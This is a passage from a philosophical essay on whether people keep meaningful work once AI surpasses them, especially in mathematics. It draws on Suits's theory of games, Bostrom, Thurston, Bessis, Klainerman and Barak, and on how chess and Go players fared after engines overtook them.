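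Some people don't mind whether humans are history's main characters. Doron Zeilberger, a mathematician at Rutgers University, looks forward to "Computerkind" doing all the serious mathematics while most people prove theorems in their spare time. He also hopes it will drop our outdated methods (Zeilberger 2026, *Opinion 196*). The reader who never expected to be the main character cared only that the story continued. It would be hard to persuade either of them to feel a loss. But that reader also wanted to hear the story, and so has some reason to share Lederman's fear that people will no longer be able to follow it.

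## The view that games and chosen difficulties can take the place of needed work

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits argued that a life of playing games would be the best life possible. He would have welcomed Zeilberger's future, in which computers do the serious mathematics and people prove theorems in their spare time. Someone who spends a month proving by hand what a machine could prove in a second is doing something much like playing golf. Most philosophers who propose games as a replacement for needed work start from Suits's account of what a game is.

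### What a game is

Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". He disagreed with Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had used games as his main example of something nobody could define, because he thought there was no single feature that all games share.

The philosopher Thomas Hurka uses golf to explain the full definition in his half of Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good* (2006). A golfer's goal is to get a ball into a hole in the ground, which anyone can describe without mentioning golf. The rules allow only some ways of getting it there, such as hitting it with a club from wherever it lies, and forbid easier ones, such as carrying it down the fairway and dropping it in. The golfer accepts these rules because without them there would be no golf. Similarly, a mountaineer wants to stand on the summit but chooses not to get there by helicopter.

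Willing acceptance matters because people often use slow methods reluctantly. Hurka's example is a farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine. He isn't playing a game, since he would use a machine if he could. He would be playing one if he owned a machine but used a scythe because he enjoyed the challenge. Capable AI could therefore turn much of today's work into games without changing what people do.

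A game also needs players who try. In *Grasshopper Theology*, Carlson and Bolt describe two of Suits's stock characters. The cheat breaks the rules to win, while the trifler follows the rules but doesn't care about winning, like someone who takes their turn at a board game while texting. Suits thinks neither is really playing. To play golf properly, you have to care about getting a ball into a hole while knowing that nobody needs it there.

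### The Grasshopper's utopia

In Aesop's fable, the ant works all summer while the grasshopper plays and then goes hungry in winter. Suits takes the grasshopper's side. He thinks work makes sense only because it gets us things worth having for their own sake. "We work so that we won't have to work," he wrote (quoted in Yorke 2019, *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay*). On his view, if machines provided everything, people would do only what they valued for its own sake.

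People who no longer needed to work could turn to music and conversation as well as games, but Suits argues that most pursuits other than games depend on something being scarce. *Are there really games in Utopia?* (Erspamer and Ridge, 2021) explains that his utopia has no economic, moral, scientific or erotic scarcity, and that he thinks art, love and friendship would disappear as a result. Games would remain because they supply their own obstacles. One of his utopians could order a house by telepathy but makes a game of building it by carpentry, because that takes more skill. A scientist could likewise make a game of working on a question that the computers had already answered.

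Suits's claim about friendship is hard to believe. Two old friends who have everything they need can still enjoy an evening's talk without making it difficult. Carlson and Bolt also point out that Suits mostly asserts, rather than argues, that games are better than other kinds of play. He is more convincing about effort, because people who want to strive in a world where nothing requires it will have to choose an obstacle.

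Erspamer and Ridge found a contradiction in Suits's argument that they say had gone unnoticed for 43 years. Suits says the rules of a game must make players less efficient, and he defines efficiency as using as little as possible of a limited resource. But his utopia has no limited resources. If a golfer there could send any number of balls into holes by thought, using a club would waste nothing, so golf would not be a game. Erspamer and Ridge suggest adopting an amendment by Hurka, under which players accept the rules because they want the challenge. A hole in one would still be difficult in utopia, so golf would still be a game under this amendment.

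Suits raises a worry of his own at the end of the book, where the Grasshopper has a vision in which utopia's carpenters and scientists decide that their lives are hardly worth living if they are only games. They persuade themselves that people need houses built by hand, and that old scientific problems need solving again. If anyone convinced them that they were playing, they would feel that their lives had been nothing, and might vanish. Research Outreach's *Envisioning Utopia* (2020) calls this a choice between delusion and oblivion. The philosopher Deborah Vossen, whose work it describes, looks for a way out in the experience of being "in the zone". That experience might help during a match, but the carpenters would probably have their doubts afterwards.

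Yorke objects instead that a culture without practical needs would be so unlike ours that we can't know what its games would be like. We therefore have no good reason to accept that they would make an ideal life.

### Why games might be worth playing

Hurka thinks games are good in themselves, largely because they are hard, though he doesn't think they are the supreme good. Like Gwen Bradford, he connects difficulty with achievement. Tying a shoelace isn't an achievement for most people, and building a successful business is a greater achievement than making a single sale. The rules of rock, paper, scissors forbid the easiest way to win, which is to wait and see what your opponent throws, but the game is still easy, so playing it isn't worth much.

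Bradford explains difficulty in terms of effort, whereas Hurka looks mostly at how a person's goals fit together. Suppose a climber needs two camps to reach a summit, and each camp requires two jobs, such as fixing ropes and carrying up food, so she has seven goals in all. In Hurka's deliberately artificial model, each goal she achieves counts for one unit, plus one for every other goal she achieved as a means to it. The four jobs count for one each, the two camps for three each and the summit for seven, which makes 17. Seven unrelated goals would count for only seven. The summit's seven units count even if reaching it is pointless in itself, but she loses them if bad luck stops her just below the top.

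Hurka thinks that loving the difficulty is a further good. His example is the baseball player Pete Rose, whom people disliked for how much he would do to win. During a 1975 World Series game, Rose told an opposing coach that, win or lose, they were in the greatest game ever played. His team lost that night, and he said much the same afterwards.

Hurka concedes that we should admire Tiger Woods and Garry Kasparov less than Nelson Mandela. If two activities are equally hard and one of them also frees a nation, that one is better in itself as well as more useful. In Suits's utopia, people could copy every step of farming or medicine, but they would never feed or cure anyone who would otherwise have stayed hungry or ill, because pushing a button would produce the food and the cures. Hurka compares this with G. E. Moore's observation that the best possible world could not contain compassion for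 real pain. He still thinks such a utopia might be better on balance, which puts him close to Lederman.

Tasioulas, in his half of *Games and the Good*, holds that the main good in games is play. He and Josiah Ober suggest in a piece for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI that factory workers who have a kick-about in their lunch break are probably after fun more than athletic achievement. C. Thi Nguyen, whose view Hurka (2022) discusses, stresses the beauty that players can find in their own actions, such as an elegant move. AI does little to threaten either good, and people still play chess and Go with each other although machines play far better. But a player can enjoy both goods without being needed by anyone.

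### Danaher's life of games

In *In Defence of the Post-Work Future*, Danaher (2019) accepts that the machines that end paid work will probably also take over scientific discovery and the relief of suffering. He had earlier hoped that people could keep up by enhancing their abilities with technology, but he now doubts that the technology will arrive in time and thinks that, if it did, it might put people back to work. He instead recommends withdrawing into a life of games, family and friends, and leaving useful work to machines.

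He adds to Suits's definition the condition that a game's outcome must be trivial. Winning doesn't cure a disease or add to human knowledge, except by accident. But the skills and friendships people develop through a game can be real.

Danaher's best argument is that people could do better craftwork if they didn't depend on it for a living. A cabinetmaker may use a cheap joint because her customers won't pay for a good one. If she didn't need their money, she could take as long as the work required. Danaher follows the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre in thinking that virtues such as courage make sense only within particular activities, and that people can exercise them in football as well as in war. He also defends idleness, because people who don't have to please an employer are freer to live as they choose.

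A chair joint is good partly because someone will sit on the chair. If machines made better chairs for everyone, a cabinetmaker could still insist on making good joints, but her standard would come from a time when people needed her chairs to hold them.

Danaher expects readers to object that they would much rather help to cure diseases than play games. He replies that they may have no right to insist on helping. If self-driving cars are safer, it is wrong to go on driving and put other people at risk, and the same could become true of medicine. That seems right, and it means some people might have a duty to give up such work even if they found games a poor replacement.

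### Bostrom's five-part defence

Bostrom relies on games less than Suits or Danaher does. He sets out what The Independent describes as "five rings of defence" against futility, which he calls hedonic valence, experience texture, autotelic activity, artificial purpose and sociocultural entanglement.

Hedonic valence is how good life feels. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, someone walks through the woods at sunrise while technology gives her the joy she felt at the birth of her first child. Experience texture is what she experiences, and the aim is for her pleasure to come from something worth her attention. Technology might give her the judgement of a great literary critic, and she could then spend decades on Shakespeare. After she had exhausted Shakespeare, Bostrom suggests, a cup of tea on her 200th birthday might be as good as one a century earlier.

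Autotelic activity means doing things for their own sake, such as walking the dog or playing the piano, so that a person isn't only a spectator. Artificial purpose gives a person a goal, as when someone decides to climb Everest on foot. Sociocultural entanglement covers purposes that come from ties to other people and to a culture. For example, a parent who wants a present to show her son what he means to her may have to make it herself.

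A person needs only to pay attention to enjoy pleasure and great art. She could become needed again through goals and other people, but one of Bostrom's schemes for this is very strange. One person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest. The climber can then save the first person from sadness, and the pledge has helped the climber by providing a purpose. Astral Codex Ten describes this as a little gimmicky. I would go further, because the scheme creates a problem only so that someone can solve it.

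A more natural version, which Astral Codex Ten also mentions, is competing in an event your community cares about, such as the World Cup. On a much smaller scale, a Sunday football team with ten players needs an eleventh. A robot might score more goals, but it won't do if the others want a match among friends. The eleventh player is needed in a real though modest way, and that need doesn't depend on anyone promising to be miserable.

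Some philosophers would want more than this. Hammerton discusses Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces some of it. People whose efforts made no difference could not meet that condition. Bostrom asks why it wouldn't be enough to love and appreciate what is good. Hammerton replies that Bostrom doesn't defend his own theory of meaning against its rivals, or explain how to weigh rich experiences against a loss of meaning. Someone who admires a hospital that runs well without her may be a very good person, but her life still seems to lack something a nurse's life had when patients depended on the nurse.

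### Whether games can be serious enough

O'Brien's *All Play and No Work?* argues against both Suits and Danaher. O'Brien thinks the threat to work like research and art is harder to deal with than the threat to work that is merely useful. A cleaner who hated the job and takes up chess has probably gained, but a biologist who does the same has exchanged a difficult activity that added to what people know for one that doesn't.

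Ober and Tasioulas similarly doubt that chess, golf or table tennis could give most people what they get from working as a nurse, plumber or teacher, because the goals of games are trivial. As evidence, they mention people who find no fulfilment in well-paid but pointless office jobs, however challenging the tasks are. But the comparison isn't quite fair to games because, as Danaher points out, people in pointless jobs need the income, so they haven't freely chosen their obstacles the way a golfer has.

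Yudkowsky complains that video games have no lasting consequences. Once a player switches off the console, her victory makes no difference to the rest of her life. The complaint is fair for many video games but less so for sport. People still talk about Roger Bannister running a mile in under four minutes in 1954. But a record matters mainly to people who care about the sport, whereas penicillin saved patients who had never heard of Alexander Fleming, who discovered it.

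Games may also feel serious partly because of real stakes outside them. Millions of people followed the 1972 world chess championship partly because an American was playing a Soviet champion during the Cold War. Suits invented a businessman, J. B. Lovegold, who realises he has been keeping a weaker competitor in business because he enjoys competing. Yorke retells the story as a case of someone playing a game without knowing it. But the competitor presumably needed the income, and Lovegold might have found the contest duller if nothing real had been at stake.

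This worry is only partly right, since a crossword can absorb someone who has no rival or audience. It applies more strongly to games that copy useful work. A woman who plays at medicine in a world without illness would be following procedures that doctors developed to keep patients alive. After a few centuries, she might well wonder why those procedures included steps such as washing her hands.

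Sport could also lose its suspense. Astral Codex Ten imagines a computer that predicts exactly how much people will be able to lift in two years, based on their genes and training. The winner would be whichever of the few people with the best genes followed the training plan most closely. Bostrom briefly suggests zones where utopia is suspended and no machine will rescue a climber who falls into a crevasse. That would bring back real danger, and climbers on the same rope would need each other as much as they do now. But Astral Codex Ten asks what should happen if a climber in the crevasse changes their mind. Most people would probably want to send the machine, and once climbers expected that, much of the danger would be gone.

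### Purposes that are real without being practical

If you promised your sister that you would sing at her wedding, a machine could sing better, but it couldn't keep your promise for you, and she would have a real complaint if you stayed at home. Singing for her isn't a game in Suits's sense, because you aren't looking for an obstacle and would gladly have a better voice.

Traditions can work the same way. Astral Codex Ten observes that no robot could attend an Easter service or keep the Yom Kippur fast for a person. An atheist might honour a hard-working grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her, since only they can do that. If such purposes would survive in utopia, Suits was wrong to think that playing games would be the only worthwhile activity there.

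Astral Codex Ten treats religion as a less certain case, because people might find out which religion was true, or have no unmet needs to pray about. Promises don't face that problem, but they may not fill much of a life. Occasions like a sister's wedding are rare, and honoring a grandmother's request to be remembered takes little time. People could make more promises to fill the time, but many of these would start to look like the pledge about Everest. A good test is whether your sister would still want you to sing at her wedding if you already had plenty to do.

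### Cowen's surfeit of meaning

The economist Tyler Cowen expects people to have too much meaning in their lives, rather than too little, for quite a long time. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a July talk at Google DeepMind, Cowen (2026) argues that people will have to rebuild all human institutions around AI. The United States took 40 years to make the best use of electricity. He expects AI to spread faster than that, but not within a year or two, because people are slow. Someone who helps Kenya adopt AI in a way that Kenyans accept might save 73 lives, or 73,000. On his account, people would therefore have plenty of needed work before they had to rely on games.

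Other sources of meaning in the talk depend on people caring that a human did something. Cowen expects AI to beat philosophers easily at proofs, but he thinks a Taylor Swift song has a special meaning because a woman in love is singing it. Since GPT-4 came out, he has made about two and a half times as many in-person appearances and writes fewer books. He also expects people to keep debating where political legitimacy lies, even when AI can debate it better. As in a game, they would be turning down a more efficient means, but they would do so because they wanted to settle the question themselves, like the residents who built their own flood wall.

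Cowen's evidence for an excess of meaning is thin. Much of it comes from his own busy life. AI companies release new models so often that he sometimes wishes they would wait a week, and he says an 18-year-old would have to work hard to keep up. Some of the early-career mathematicians in the MIT students' survey seem to have felt the same pressure, yet most respondents said they had become less motivated to do research. AI can evidently keep people busy while making their work seem less worth doing.

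Cowen thinks leisure will come eventually. He pictures years of intense work followed by a long period in which people might pick up a flute, pet a sheep or visit their great-grandchildren. He is 64 and expects to see that leisure only if AI greatly extends his life, perhaps to 112.

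## The view that people will still have problems and understanding of their own

Suits, Danaher and Bostrom all look for something to replace work that needs doing. Some mathematicians think people won't need a replacement, because AI doesn't take away the most valuable part of research. They make two claims, often together, though either could be true without the other. One is that the product of research is human understanding, which nobody can have for someone else. The other is that worthwhile problems never run out, so people will always have one to work on. If only the first is true, the eel biologist can still get what matters by working through the machine's answer, whereas with only the second, that answer may do little for her but she can look for another question.

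### Nobody can understand for someone else

The classic statement of the claim about understanding comes from *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), by the American mathematician William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal in 1982. Thurston began by asking how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, rather than how they prove theorems. He noticed that people new to computers might print out the first 10,000 prime numbers and then find that they had no use for the list, because they wanted to understand something.

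His larger example was the four-colour theorem, according to which four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in the 1970s with a massive computer calculation, and the proof caused a long controversy. Thurston thought the controversy had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was correct. In his view, mathematicians wanted a proof that a person could understand, in addition to knowing that the theorem was true.

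One person can't simply hand understanding to another. A student can think of a derivative as the slope of a curve, as the speed of something at one instant, or as what the curve looks like under a stronger and stronger microscope. Thurston remembered absorbing each of these as something new and spending much time reconciling it with the others. An AI could explain all of them well on one page, but the student would still have to absorb them.

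Bostrom imagines a machine that writes knowledge into the brain. Anyone who used it would still gain an understanding of their own, but without the effort. The claim that people will have their own understanding could therefore be true even if nobody had to work for that understanding. This means the claim offers nothing to someone who valued the work.

Thurston's career gives another reason for caution. As a graduate student he began working on foliations, a branch of geometry, and quickly proved several dramatic theorems. Within a couple of years other mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising one another to stay out, saying that he was "cleaning it out". Thurston thought that many interesting questions remained and that people could probably have solved them. He attributed the departures partly to his papers, which were hard to learn from, and partly to his mistaken assumption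 that his colleagues wanted answers. He came to think that they wanted to understand the subject themselves and, in a profession that depends on credit, to be credited with theorems of their own.

When Thurston moved on to the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, he sent notes on his way of thinking to about 1,200 people, and was slow to publish some theorems he knew how to prove so that others could get credit for them. Unlike foliations, that subject thrived. The exodus from foliations shows that a good supply of open problems wasn't enough to keep people there once someone much faster had arrived. It doesn't show that understanding would also have failed to keep them, because Thurston's earlier papers were so hard to read.

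### Theorems as a stand-in for ideas

David Bessis's *The fall of the theorem economy* (April 2026) explains why mathematicians rewarded theorems if they were after understanding. Bessis, a former research mathematician who left to found a machine-learning company, considers one result in an unpublished paper to be his second best, and says it was shockingly easy to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to state. He then used one of those definitions to settle a well-known conjecture, which made his reputation. He calls the David who solved the conjecture "a social parasite" on the David who wrote the definitions, whom he considers the better mathematician.

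Bessis argues that this arrangement worked well until recently. It is hard to judge whether a new concept is good, but easy to tell whether someone has solved a famous problem. People could rarely solve one without inventing a useful concept, so a solution was good evidence of such a concept. AI weakens that evidence because it can produce a correct proof without any concept that people can identify and reuse.

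Bessis's example is a start-up called Math Inc, which had AI translate Maryna Viazovska's prize-winning work on packing spheres into Lean. A group of volunteers had been working on the same task for years. The AI's version was 200,000 lines long and had few definitions that others could build on, so most of the useful work remained. As with foliations, there was still plenty to understand, but Math Inc had already been recognized for being first, and nobody would get much credit for tidying up.

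Bessis doesn't rest his case on AI staying bad at this. He expects machines to surpass people eventually in every kind of mathematical creativity, including the invention of concepts. If people are still around, he thinks, they will still want to understand the world. He points out that industrial robots are far stronger than we are, yet we go to the gym. (The comparison is imperfect, since most people go to the gym partly for their health.)

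### Litt's library

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, applied the claim about understanding to an extreme case in his essay *Mathematics in the Library of Babel* (February 2026). In his thought experiment, as described in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, superintelligent AIs have filled a library with every possible proof. A mathematician can read any of them, but she can never write one that isn't already there. Litt thinks mathematicians in the library would be "unbelievably excited, and immediately get to work". He told the magazine that his job wouldn't change at all, because the job now is to try to understand things.

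It is easy to believe that people will still have problems and understanding of their own for the first few years. If AI filled a library with answers to open questions, a number theorist could look up the ones she had wondered about since she was a student, and could spend a decade on one shelf. She might be the first person to understand a particular proof, and her colleagues might need her to explain it. But once an AI librarian could find the right book for each reader and explain it better than she could, other people would no longer learn from her, though she could still learn as much as she liked.

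Kirwin Hampshire, an aspiring mathematician, calls this sort of consolation evasive in *The Dark Night of Mathematics*, written in the summer of 2026 after AI had produced several major counterexamples. Hampshire imagines telling an author that she may never write again, but may still interpret, appraise and enjoy other people's books. Most authors would find that unbearable, however good the books were. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody would stop a mathematician from looking for her own proof before looking up the existing one. But she would know that the proof was already there, as someone doing a crossword knows that the setter has the answers.

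Hampshire's deeper objection is that learning old mathematics is moving partly because another person discovered it. If so, reading a machine's proof would be a poorer experience even for someone who never hoped to discover anything. This is probably true for some people, including Steven Strogatz, who feels that Archimedes was writing to him. But it can't be true of all understanding, because the biologist could still be delighted to learn how eels find their route to the sea, even though nobody designed it.

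Bessis describes an experience that gives Litt some support. Soon after what felt like a stroke of genius, he discovered that his idea was essentially the same as an existing construction in a distant branch of mathematics. He still regards that moment as the high point of his career, and says he doesn't really care whether the idea was original. So learning that others had an idea first need not spoil a discovery. However, Bessis had worked the idea out himself before he learned that others had it, and he used it to solve a problem that nobody had solved. In Litt's library he could have had the flash of recognition, but somebody would already have solved the problem.

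### Whether the problems run out

*Thurston's Paean*, by Susam, quotes part of Thurston's reply to a student who feared that mathematics belonged to people like Gauss and Euler and had nothing left for anyone else. Thurston wrote that everyone understands a few things clearly and many things murkily, so "there is no way to run out of ideas in need of clarification".

But an endless supply of problems doesn't guarantee that any will be left for people. There are infinitely many multiplications that nobody has ever done, yet nobody now earns a living doing them by hand, because machines are so much better at arithmetic. The claim that people will still have problems to solve therefore also requires either a kind of problem that people solve better than AI or a reason for people to keep solving problems that AI could solve.

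In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Sergiu Klainerman (2026), who studies the equations of black holes, thinks the creative core of mathematics is discovering concepts, and that AI's results so far don't show that it can do this. His best example concerns equations such as x⁵ − x − 1 = 0. Schoolchildren learn a formula for quadratic equations, and there are longer formulas for equations whose highest power is x³ or x⁴. In the 1820s, Niels Henrik Abel proved that no formula using only arithmetic and roots works for every equation whose highest power is x⁵. His proof settled the question, but Évariste Galois found the structure behind it. Galois attached to each equation a collection of symmetries, or ways of swapping its solutions without disturbing the relations between them, and showed that these symmetries determine whether the equation can be solved using only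 arithmetic and roots.

Klainerman says that mathematicians have almost forgotten Abel's original proof, whereas Galois's idea transformed algebra and became basic to much of science. If AI produces proofs like Abel's, people can look for ideas like Galois's. For example, Klainerman contributed to a proof that certain black holes are stable. It runs to well over 2,000 pages, and he can think of no more important goal than finding a shorter proof that shows why the result is true.

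### Whether AI can invent concepts

In October 2026, Klainerman called it irresponsible of Jacob Tsimerman, one of that year's Fields Medallists, to predict that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years. Tsimerman's prediction covered new conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman also thought that handing all theorem-proving to AI was still far from reality. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came weeks later. His remark about theorem-proving now looks too confident, but what the proof implies about concepts is less clear.

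If a person had proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2020, nearly everyone would have assumed that they had found a deep new idea, for the reason Bessis gives. That assumption isn't safe for a machine's proof, which may contain a concept as good as Galois's or may be an enormous assembly of known methods. The people writing a readable guide to the proof are the most likely to find out which. Even a good idea can take time to be recognized. Galois died in 1832, and his main work did not appear in print until 1846. The results since October therefore neither confirm nor refute Klainerman's claim.

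They do make Klainerman's line between combining existing techniques and making conceptual advances look less sharp. Bessis thinks that a huge amount of mathematics consists of connections nobody has noticed, because a mathematician reads perhaps a few hundred papers in a career, out of millions. AI can learn from nearly all of them. The counterexample to Erdős's conjecture in May, which brought number theory into geometry, is a connection of this kind. Klainerman would call it combining existing techniques. But one of his examples of a great conceptual advance is Descartes's use of algebra to do geometry, which Bessis describes as noticing that two existing subjects were essentially one. If connecting distant subjects can be a conceptual discovery, AI may be closer to making such discoveries than Klainerman allows.

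Klainerman argues more generally that AI systems learn by improving their score on a goal that people have set, and he asks what score could have led from Newton's physics to Einstein's. But human brains evolved without any selection for discovering general relativity, and they were still able to discover it.

People may have another role, even if AI invents plenty of concepts. Akshay Venkatesh, in *Human mathematics in the age of reasoning machines*, argues that mathematical concepts suit the minds that use them. He compared his solution to a problem about whole numbers a and b with one by AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system. Venkatesh worked with the remainders after dividing by one prime number at a time, because most of school algebra still works there and he could use habits from childhood. AlphaProof went directly to the remainders after dividing by ab + 1. This deals with many primes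 at once, but ordinary division can fail, which made Venkatesh uncomfortable but evidently didn't hinder AlphaProof.

In a more extreme case, a program called OTTER helped to show that a single equation can define a group, the kind of structure Galois used. The equation is correct but almost impossible to grasp. "I could never use this definition in my course," Venkatesh writes. People may therefore always need concepts that suit them. An AI could learn to supply those too, but only people could say whether they had understood. That gives people a permanent part in mathematics, though a much smaller one than Galois had.

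### Hope without a human specialty

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, defends a future for human mathematicians without claiming that they will be better than AI at anything. In Windows on Theory's *Math after AI*, he writes that anyone who hopes AI can't pose problems, explain results or build theories is "bound to be disappointed". But he expects people to keep up with what AI discovers. Our brains are much like those of our cave-dwelling ancestors, yet universities routinely teach quantum mechanics to undergraduates, because generations of scientists found better ways to present what they knew. Barak expects AI to do the same with its own findings.

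If he is right, Lederman's fear of becoming like a cockroach is exaggerated, at least for people willing to study. Barak accepts that we might not follow every step of a proof, and compares this with trusting a computer to multiply two large numbers. That is reasonable as long as people can follow the main idea. Someone who also has to take the main idea on trust knows that the theorem is true, but understands it no better than the people in Thurston's story understood their list of primes.

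Barak also gives a practical reason to keep people in research. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found any warlike purpose for number theory or relativity, and thought it unlikely anyone would for many years. Number theory is now the basis of much cryptography, and satellite navigation relies on relativity. Barak argues that because the benefits of curiosity are so hard to predict and take so long to arrive, we couldn't soon check whether AI researchers on their own were doing as well as people would have. He concludes that it would be unwise to replace human scientists any time soon.

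This is a good argument for caution over the next few decades. It gets weaker as AI builds a track record, and it would make human researchers valuable as insurance, which is not quite the role most of them hoped for. Barak also gives a simpler reason, that curiosity-driven science is good in itself and number theory would have been beautiful even without cryptography. That reason would hold however good AI's record became, but it doesn't imply that anyone needs a particular person's number theory.

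### Whether understanding was always the point

Mathematicians began to stress understanding just as machines learned to prove theorems, and the timing is suspicious. Kevin Buzzard, in his Xena post, reports that people on social media accuse them of moving the goalposts to survive. He admits that a few years ago many mathematicians would happily have agreed that the biggest prizes go to whoever proves the hardest theorems. But he thinks the accusation is unfair, because experts have known for decades that prize-winning work brings "a big dollop of new understanding" along with the theorem.

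The record partly supports Buzzard. Thurston published his essay almost thirty years before ChatGPT, and the argument over the four-colour theorem is older still. But Thurston was not impartial. In 1993, Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had published an article that used his work as an example of mathematicians claiming results before writing full proofs. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote his essay often forget he was defending his own mathematics. Hanna and Larvor, in *As Thurston Says?* (2020), call the essay an argument about how mathematicians should work, rather than a description of how they all do.

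The mathematicians Jaffe and Quinn disagreed with Thurston at the time. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they said he was describing the kind of understanding a teacher might want to give students, which they thought was enough to appreciate a subject but usually not enough to use or develop it. They thought mastery came from detailed written proofs. Hanna and Larvor say nobody denies that understanding matters. The dispute was over what it takes to have it. If Jaffe and Quinn were right, someone who has only read an AI's clear explanation may understand less than they think.

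Hardy's view is harder to fit into Buzzard's account. Bessis quotes Hardy's verdict that "exposition, criticism, appreciation, is work for second-rate minds". Bessis says mathematicians complained about this attitude in private but still gave the best jobs to people who proved the hardest theorems. He admits that the new emphasis on comprehension sounds like "an all-too-convenient excuse", though he had made the same case in a book five years earlier.

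Mathematicians valued understanding long before AI, but many also valued being the one who found it. The MIT students' survey suggests this too, since many respondents rejected the job of explaining machines' proofs. People who say in 2026 that only understanding ever mattered are leaving out part of what they wanted, although a person can discover late, and under pressure, which of the two they cared about more.

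### Having knowledge and adding to it

Someone brought up to admire discoverers, as Lederman was, may want to add to human knowledge as well as learn it, and a library can help only with the learning. But Lederman also values understanding, so he could agree with Thurston that the eel biologist keeps something important when she reads the machine's paper. If she works through it carefully, she may understand eels as well as if she had found the answer herself.

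She still won't have been first, though Thurston told the student that being the first person to set foot on some square metre of land is "really secondary". He may have been right, but he had been first many times, and he acknowledged in his essay that his position left him with little need to compete for more credit. A student who has never proved anything new is in a different position, as was Scott when he saw Amundsen's flag.

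Fisheries managers won't need her either, since they can also read the paper or ask the AI to explain it. Thurston compared mathematics to football, in which one or two people score but the whole team makes the goals possible. Theorems are wasted if nobody else learns them, so someone has to spread the ideas. That made ordinary mathematicians useful in 1994, when a specialist could explain to a colleague in minutes what might take days to learn from a paper. An AI that explains well to everyone would take over most of that work.

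Thurston also noticed that most mathematicians don't like to be lonely. They find it hard to stay excited about a subject, even when they are making progress, unless colleagues share their excitement. So six people who meet to work through a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would still need one another, even if an AI could explain every step better than any of them.

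## How people have fared when their work became unnecessary

Nobody knows whether mathematicians would keep meeting for decades to read machines' proofs. But machines have outplayed chess and Go players for years, and other people have lost their jobs or could afford to give them up. Their experience is the best evidence about whether anything can replace needed work, though all of them lived in societies where other people still had plenty of needed work to do.

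### Chess and Go since the machines won

IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, in 1997. Klowden and Tao (2026) recall in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that people largely stopped treating chess as a good measure of intelligence once engines could win by mechanical search. People kept playing it, though, and Chess.com, the largest chess site, passed 100 million members in December 2022. Many of those accounts are idle, and lockdowns and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* brought in a lot of players, so the figure doesn't show that engines helped. But millions of people took up a game at which a free phone app could beat them every time.

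Engines have made top-level chess duller in one respect. Professionals memorise long openings that engines have checked, so two grandmasters may play many moves before either has to think. Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated player, chose not to defend his world title in 2023 because he lacked the motivation. He has since promoted a version of chess that shuffles the back-row pieces before each game, which makes memorised openings useless. Players added this new obstacle to replace difficulty that engines had removed, much as Suits would have expected.

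Computers took longer to win at Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other, and there are far too many possible positions for a program to search them all. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. More than 200 million people watched, according to The Star's *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns* (2024), which reprints a New York Times interview with Lee.

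Ten years after AlphaGo, people still follow human Go players. *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* (Griffin, 2026) reproduces a feature by Michelle Kim for MIT Technology Review, in which the commentator Park Jeong-sang says games between programs aren't much fun because they are too complex for fans to follow and too free of mistakes to be exciting. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, spends most of his waking hours before a match studying with the program KataGo, but he says he can still play Go that "tells a story that only a human can".

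Go is a better model for some activities than for others. Shin has a role that no machine can take because fans want to watch a person, whereas hardly anyone would pay to watch a mathematician prove a lemma. Go players also never supplied anything other people urgently needed, so they had less to lose than a nurse or a cancer researcher would.

### How the best players changed

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues studied how AI affected the way people play Go. They analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, they used the program KataGo to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the best move the program could find. The quality of play barely changed for 66 years,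 then improved sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of similar programs in 2017.

Players also became more inventive, at least by one measure. Shin and colleagues looked for the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found earlier in their records. These new moves began to come earlier in the game and got better. Before AI, they were on average about 0.6 points worse than familiar moves on the study's quality index. Afterwards the difference was less than 0.1, although familiar moves had improved too.

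Memorising the AI's moves can't fully explain why players improved. When the researchers excluded moves that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40% of the total, they found a similar improvement in the rest. Play also improved after move 20, by which point 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. But the study compares play before and after 2016 without a group of professionals who never had access to AI, so it can't rule out other causes. The blogger TuesdayBornWhale, a competitive player who trains with AI, thinks the same data show only a minimal effect on how well people play (*Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, 2025).

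Many professionals describe the change differently. Players used to show their personalities in the first 50 moves, but Griffin reports that those moves now often match what AI suggests. Ke Jie, the Chinese champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said in 2021 that seeing the same openings over and over was tiring and painful. This needn't contradict Shin and colleagues, because a move that no one has played before can still be one that AI would suggest. A player who finds the program's move in an unfamiliar position has played well and may have understood something, but is following the program rather than contributing a new idea.

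AI has also changed who can become strong at Go. Players used to train under the top men, in circles that women found hard to enter. Now anyone can study with KataGo. In 2022 Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament, and in 2024 Kim Chae-young won the Korean league's postseason playoffs as the only woman taking part. Kim said that checking men's games with AI had shown her that the men made mistakes too. This is an example of what Scripter calls achievement spread. But in a July lecture reported in 서울신문's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌* (2026), Lee said that the strongest players use AI best and have pulled further ahead of the rest.

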